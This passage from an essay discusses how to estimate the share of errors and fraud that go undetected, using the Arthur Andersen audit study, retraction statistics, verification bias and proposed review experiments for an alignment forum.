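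### Arthur Andersen's clients

Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in autumn 2001. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the extra scrutiny that Andersen's former clients then faced to estimate how much fraud normally escapes detection. They compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. These frauds began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

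The estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to have committed fraud. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients. If both hold,

normal catch rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct. The counts for each group below follow from the totals and ratios they report.

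| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases from the US securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because new auditors were well placed to find that sort of misconduct. Pooling them gives a catch rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which implies that about two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected. "Fraud" here means alleged misconduct, since the companies settled the lawsuits before any verdict, and a restatement needn't involve intent.

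The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, and that error makes the normal catch rate look too high. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud, the normal catch rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. The 33% is therefore an upper limit, as long as the first assumption holds. By one estimate, the company's old audit partner moved to the new firm and kept the account in about a quarter of cases, which probably made the extra scrutiny less thorough. The scandals also made auditors and regulators more alert at other companies, which would make normal detection look better than it is.

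Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference between Andersen's clients and other companies in eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct between 1998 and 2000, after allowing for size, debt and industry. This supports the first assumption, which seems harder to defend given Andersen's reputation after Enron. Some doubt remains about restatements, which affected 16.4% of Andersen's clients and 13.7% of other companies in that period, though chance could easily explain the gap. If the gap was real, Andersen's clients had about 1.2 times as many misstatements to find, and the catch rate for restatements would be 40% instead of 34%.

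Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups. This makes it less likely that Andersen's clients were simply more prone to fraud. It also suggests that the extra scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If the scrutiny had only exposed frauds sooner, fewer would have been left to find at the former Andersen clients in the later period.

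False alarms are a harder problem for this comparison. A new auditor who fears blame for the previous auditor's mistakes may restate accounts that another careful auditor would have accepted. That would raise the count for former Andersen clients and make the normal catch rate look too low. The ceiling is valid only if the additional restatements were as likely to correct real errors as the ordinary ones.

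### Journals with more readers

Prominent journals consistently have more readers than obscure ones, so people probably find a larger share of their errors. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007), in *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, used this difference to adjust the retraction rate of biomedical articles. The raw rate was 0.0063%. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, the adjusted rate would be between 0.1% and 1%, or 16 to 160 times as high, if every journal received the same scrutiny as those in the top tier. In the most pessimistic case, journals should have retracted more than 100,000 articles published between 1950 and 2004.

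The adjustment uses a journal's impact factor, which measures how often other articles cite it. Cokol and colleagues concluded that scrutiny after publication rises roughly in proportion to impact factor, while scrutiny before publication is similar across journals. For example, if a famous journal retracts 10 in 10,000 articles and an obscure one retracts 1 in 10,000, and both publish flawed articles equally often, then readers of the obscure journal catch a tenth as many of the flaws. The adjustment corrects for this by raising the obscure journal's rate to 10 in 10,000.

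But articles don't end up in journals at random. Famous journals look for surprising results, which are more likely to be wrong, and they may attract more fraud because a paper there does more for a career. If their articles were three times as likely to be flawed, the obscure journal's adjusted rate would be about 3 in 10,000 instead of 10. If obscure journals publish worse work, 10 would be too low. The adjusted rate also leaves out flaws that readers of top journals miss. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can be flawed without anyone thinking it bad enough to retract, so even a complete count of retractions would understate serious flaws.

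Later figures give the adjustment only modest support. *Surveillance of clinical research integrity in medically assisted reproduction* found 2,458 retracted studies among 523,067 records on infertility and fertility care, or 0.47%, which is within the adjusted range even before adjustment. But *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* found 292 retractions among 679,874 papers from 2014 to 2024, or 0.043%. Fertility research may have about 11 times as many bad papers per article as urology, or people may have searched it harder. The fertility figure shows that a rate far above 0.006% is possible, but choosing between these explanations again requires separating how common bad papers are from how hard people looked for them.

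Karma could serve as the impact factor of an alignment forum. One could measure how often readers correct the highest-karma posts and assume the same error rate for the rest. That assumption would be weak, because voters tend to reward novelty and confidence as well as accuracy. It would also be partly circular, since a good correction can lower a post's karma, as it did in the Botvinick case.

### Starting from retracted papers

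One shortcut is to start with papers already known to be bad and read what their referees wrote. Pesquisa FAPESP's *How retracted articles survived peer review* describes a study of 260 reviews of 160 papers that journals later retracted. Only 26.2% of the reviews identified some evidence of the problem that led to the retraction. Nearly half recommended acceptance or minor changes, and 8.1% recommended rejection. Referees were better at spotting problems with data, methods and results than problems with plagiarism or authorship. Those who noticed problems had been reviewing for an average of 6.2 years, compared with 4.4 for the others.

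The 26% figure doesn't show what share of serious problems referees notice, because the sample contains only accepted papers. It leaves out any that a journal turned down because a referee spotted the flaw. Suppose each paper has one referee, editors reject some share of the papers in which that referee notices a flaw, and rejected papers never appear elsewhere. Very different catch rates could then produce the same 26%, depending on how large that share is.

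| Share of papers rejected after the referee notices the flaw | Referees' true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 78% |

The sample also leaves out published papers whose flaws nobody has found. Problems that a referee can see are probably easier for readers to see too, so papers with such problems are more likely to be retracted, which would push the 26% up instead of down. The reviews also came from a website where referees had chosen to share them, and someone who missed an obvious fraud might prefer not to. These biases run in different directions, and the retracted papers don't show how large they are.

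The study can still show that particular warnings went unheeded, and that editors published papers despite 21 recommendations to reject. A fair estimate of the catch rate would have to start from all submissions, including those the journal rejects. A journal could keep the reviewers' reports on a random sample of submissions and have experts examine the same manuscripts without seeing the reports.

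### Comparing retractions across review procedures

Another approach is to compare retraction rates across journals with different review procedures. In 2018 researchers surveyed journal editors about their procedures and matched the answers to 833,172 articles published since 2000, of which journals had retracted 670. Some differences were very large. In the social sciences and humanities, 79% of all articles, but only 13% of retracted ones, had been reviewed with the authors' names hidden from referees. Articles whose referees could see the names made up 19% of the total and 87% of the retractions, so journals retracted them at about 28 times the rate.

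Like the mistake index, a retraction rate depends on how hard readers look and how willing editors are to act. The researchers knew this, but argued that many of the procedures were introduced to prevent bad research, so journals that use them are unlikely to be lax about retracting it. That is a reasonable argument about editors, but it doesn't address differences in how many people read the journals or how hard they look. A factor of 28 is also hard to attribute to hiding names. The association was strongest for retractions over faked reviews, ethical violations and misconduct, and a few journals that retracted papers in batches could account for much of the association.

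In the same data, about 0.8% of the articles appeared in journals that review papers after publication, and none of these had been retracted. The researchers suggested that those journals may deal with problems in reviews and comments instead. If so, their errors were recorded in a part of the correction record that a retraction count leaves out. A forum that almost never withdraws a post could likewise look perfect if judged by retractions.

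The survey found more retractions at journals that select papers for novelty and expected impact. Such journals may attract flawed work, or they may have more readers, as Cokol and colleagues assumed. The second explanation is less convincing here because those journals had slightly lower impact factors than the rest. The survey also found no evidence that specialist statistics reviewers or digital tools reduce retractions. This doesn't contradict the results on statcheck, because a misreported *p*-value seldom leads to a retraction, which makes retractions the wrong outcome for judging a tool that catches small errors.

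Participation was selective as well. Only 361 editors gave useful answers, about 6% of the journals reached. Journals with many retractions were over-represented, with about 30% of the sample having at least eight, compared with 10% of journals in general. To make a comparison like this informative, researchers would need to audit random articles from each group of journals instead of counting articles whose problems had already been found.

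### When people check only suspicious work

Medical researchers face a related problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. Patients with a positive result usually get a biopsy or some other definitive check, while most of those with a negative result get no further testing. The test then seems to miss few cases, because hardly anyone looks for the ones it missed. Statisticians call this verification bias, and in 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed how to correct it.

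Suppose an AI checker screens 1,000 forum posts and flags 100. Experts examine the flagged posts and find a serious error in 60 of them. The checker has a precision of 60%, but its catch rate depends on the other 900 posts. Imagine that experts look at 20 of those because readers complained about them, and find errors in five. Using only the posts that someone has checked, the catch rate would be

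60 / (60 + 5) = 92%.

Now suppose the experts instead pick 90 of the 900 unflagged posts at random and find serious errors in nine. Each post in the sample stands for ten, so about 90 unflagged posts contain an error. The catch rate is

60 / (60 + 90) = 40%.

The weighting is essential even though the sample was random, because adding the nine unweighted errors to the 60 would give the wrong figure of 60/69, or 87%.

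| | Posts | Posts checked | Errors found | Estimated posts with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 69 | 150 |

For each group, the correction multiplies the error rate among checked posts by the size of the whole group. It assumes that within each group, the decision to check a post had nothing to do with whether it contained an error. Choosing posts at random guarantees this, unlike choosing them because someone complained. Begg and Greenes also allowed for decisions that depend on recorded information. For example, if experts check long posts more often, one can do the calculation separately for long and short posts.

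The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only nine errors. The true error rate among unflagged posts could easily be from 5% to 18%, which gives a catch rate between 27% and 56%. The experts have already checked every flagged post, so narrowing this range would take a larger sample of unflagged posts.

The experts can also be wrong. If they miss the same share of errors in both groups, the estimated catch rate doesn't change, because the missing share cancels out. More likely, the errors that got past the checker are also harder for the experts to find, and the 40% is too high. Experts may also look harder at a post they know was flagged, so the organiser should mix the flagged and unflagged posts and not tell the experts which are which.

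### Reporting a range

Often nobody has checked a random sample, and no assumption about the unchecked work is convincing. It is then more honest to report the range of catch rates that the data allow. In the example, let *u* be the share of the 900 unflagged posts that contain an error. The catch rate is

60 / (60 + 900*u*).

With no information about *u*, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Each extra assumption narrows the range.

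| What is known or assumed about unflagged posts | Range for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% to 100% |
| They contain errors no more often than flagged posts do | 10% to 100% |
| Between 5% and 20% contain an error, judging by an audit of similar work | 25% to 57% |
| Experts found nine errors in a random sample of 90 | 27% to 56% |

Most people would accept the second assumption because it is weak, but it barely narrows the range. The third gives nearly the same range as the random sample, but only if the audited work is similar. Listing the assumptions together lets a reader who rejects one use the line above it instead. A single figure of 40% would hide how much of the answer came from the sample and how much from an assumption.

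The Andersen estimate can be reported in the same way. Its formula becomes

normal catch rate = 0.33 × *g* × *h*,

where *g* is the share of fraud that the extra scrutiny exposed and *h* is how common fraud was among Andersen's clients relative to other companies. If *g* is between 0.7 and 1 and *h* is between 0.8 and 1.2, the catch rate is between about 18% and 40%, before allowing for chance. These limits are only illustrations. But they show that the conclusion that most fraud escapes detection survives fairly large failures of both assumptions.

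Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. A forum that would pay for more reviewers whenever the catch rate is below 60% can decide to do so from a range of 25% to 57%. If its threshold were 40%, it would need better data.

### Experiments an alignment forum could run

Curation on alignment forums brings a post extra readers, but comparing corrections on curated and ordinary posts would mix the effect of those readers with the moderators' reasons for choosing the posts. Moderators choose posts that they think are good, important or already popular. Curated posts may contain fewer errors than other posts because moderators filter out weak work, or more because ambitious claims are easier to get wrong. The timing of curation is also a problem, since moderators may wait to see whether anyone objects, as the curator of the Botvinick post partly did.

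The two designs proposed below would avoid this problem. In the first, moderators would list posts they would be willing to promote and choose among them by lottery. They could still promote outstanding posts directly, but would leave those out of the experiment. After a year, reviewers would read a random sample from both groups without knowing which posts had won the lottery. Without this blind review, the forum would learn how much promotion raised the number of corrections but not how many errors remained.

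The main obstacle is the number of posts needed. Suppose readers expose a serious error in 5% of ordinary posts within a year and 10% of promoted ones. By a standard calculation, a forum would need about 430 posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two promotions a week, that would take about four years. A milder form of promotion, such as a day in a prominent place or an email to a dozen relevant researchers, would be easier to repeat hundreds of times, although its effect would probably be smaller. Promotion may also draw readers away from the posts that lost the lottery, which would then get less scrutiny than usual and make promotion look more useful than it is.

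The second design assigns paid reviewers at random and should need far fewer posts. An organiser would draw posts from everything on the forum, including those with no comments, and give a random half of them to a reviewer. If a serious error came to light within a year in 30% of the reviewed posts and 10% of the others, about 60 posts in each group would be enough to detect the difference. At the Alignment Journal's planned rates, 60 reviews would cost $30,000 to $120,000. The difference of 20 percentage points would be the reviewers' marginal contribution to the share of posts with a known serious error.

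The organiser could learn more by holding back some of the reviewers' reports for a month. If commenters found the same error during that time, their finding would be a genuine duplicate, and the dates would help to measure lead time. The drawback is that readers would go on relying on a claim that someone knows to be wrong. If people might act on the error, the author should probably see the report immediately. The organiser would have to settle that rule before the reviews began.

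If authors learn about the reviewer only after posting, neither design can show whether expecting review prevents errors. A research fellowship could test this by telling a random half of its fellows, before they start writing, that a paid reviewer will examine their next post. Reviewers would then check the first complete drafts from both halves without knowing which fellows had been told. If the drafts from fellows who had been told contained fewer errors, the expectation of review would be the likely reason. But fellows talk to each other, so randomising whole cohorts might be safer, though it would take longer.

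### What to log

Forums and journals could make later comparisons much easier by keeping a few records that they now mostly discard.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every review, including those that found nothing | Calculating how often reviews find errors, and telling checked work from unread work |
| When someone first noticed the error, as well as when they reported it | Measuring lead time and recognising independent finds |
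| Errors fixed before posting, and who found them | Giving draft readers credit for their catches |
| How serious each error was | Comparing channels that find different kinds of error |
| Why the reviewer examined this work | Separating random checks from checks prompted by suspicion |

Reviews that found nothing are the most likely to go unrecorded, because people rarely comment just to say that an argument seems fine. A short form would be enough to record which sections the reader checked, how long they spent and what they could not assess. A forum should treat this as a record that someone reviewed the work, not as an endorsement. A later audit can establish how well such reviews catch errors.

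People usually rely on memory for when they first noticed an error, so they should record the date at the time, even if they don't plan to comment. If Hubinger had been able to log his objection to the Botvinick post privately, the forum would have had a dated record showing that he found the problem independently, before Shah's comment appeared.

Someone who does not know which channel found an error should judge its severity. Otherwise a paid reviewer has a reason to call every error serious, and an author has a reason to call it trivial. The scale can be simple, for instance whether the error changes the main conclusion, a supporting claim, or neither.

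Private fixes are the most sensitive item because authors share early drafts partly to keep their mistakes out of public view. A forum could let authors submit only error counts, broken down by severity and by who found the error, and publish totals for the whole site. Some authors would still leave out embarrassing errors. Comparing a few volunteers' reports with their saved drafts would give some idea of how often this happens.
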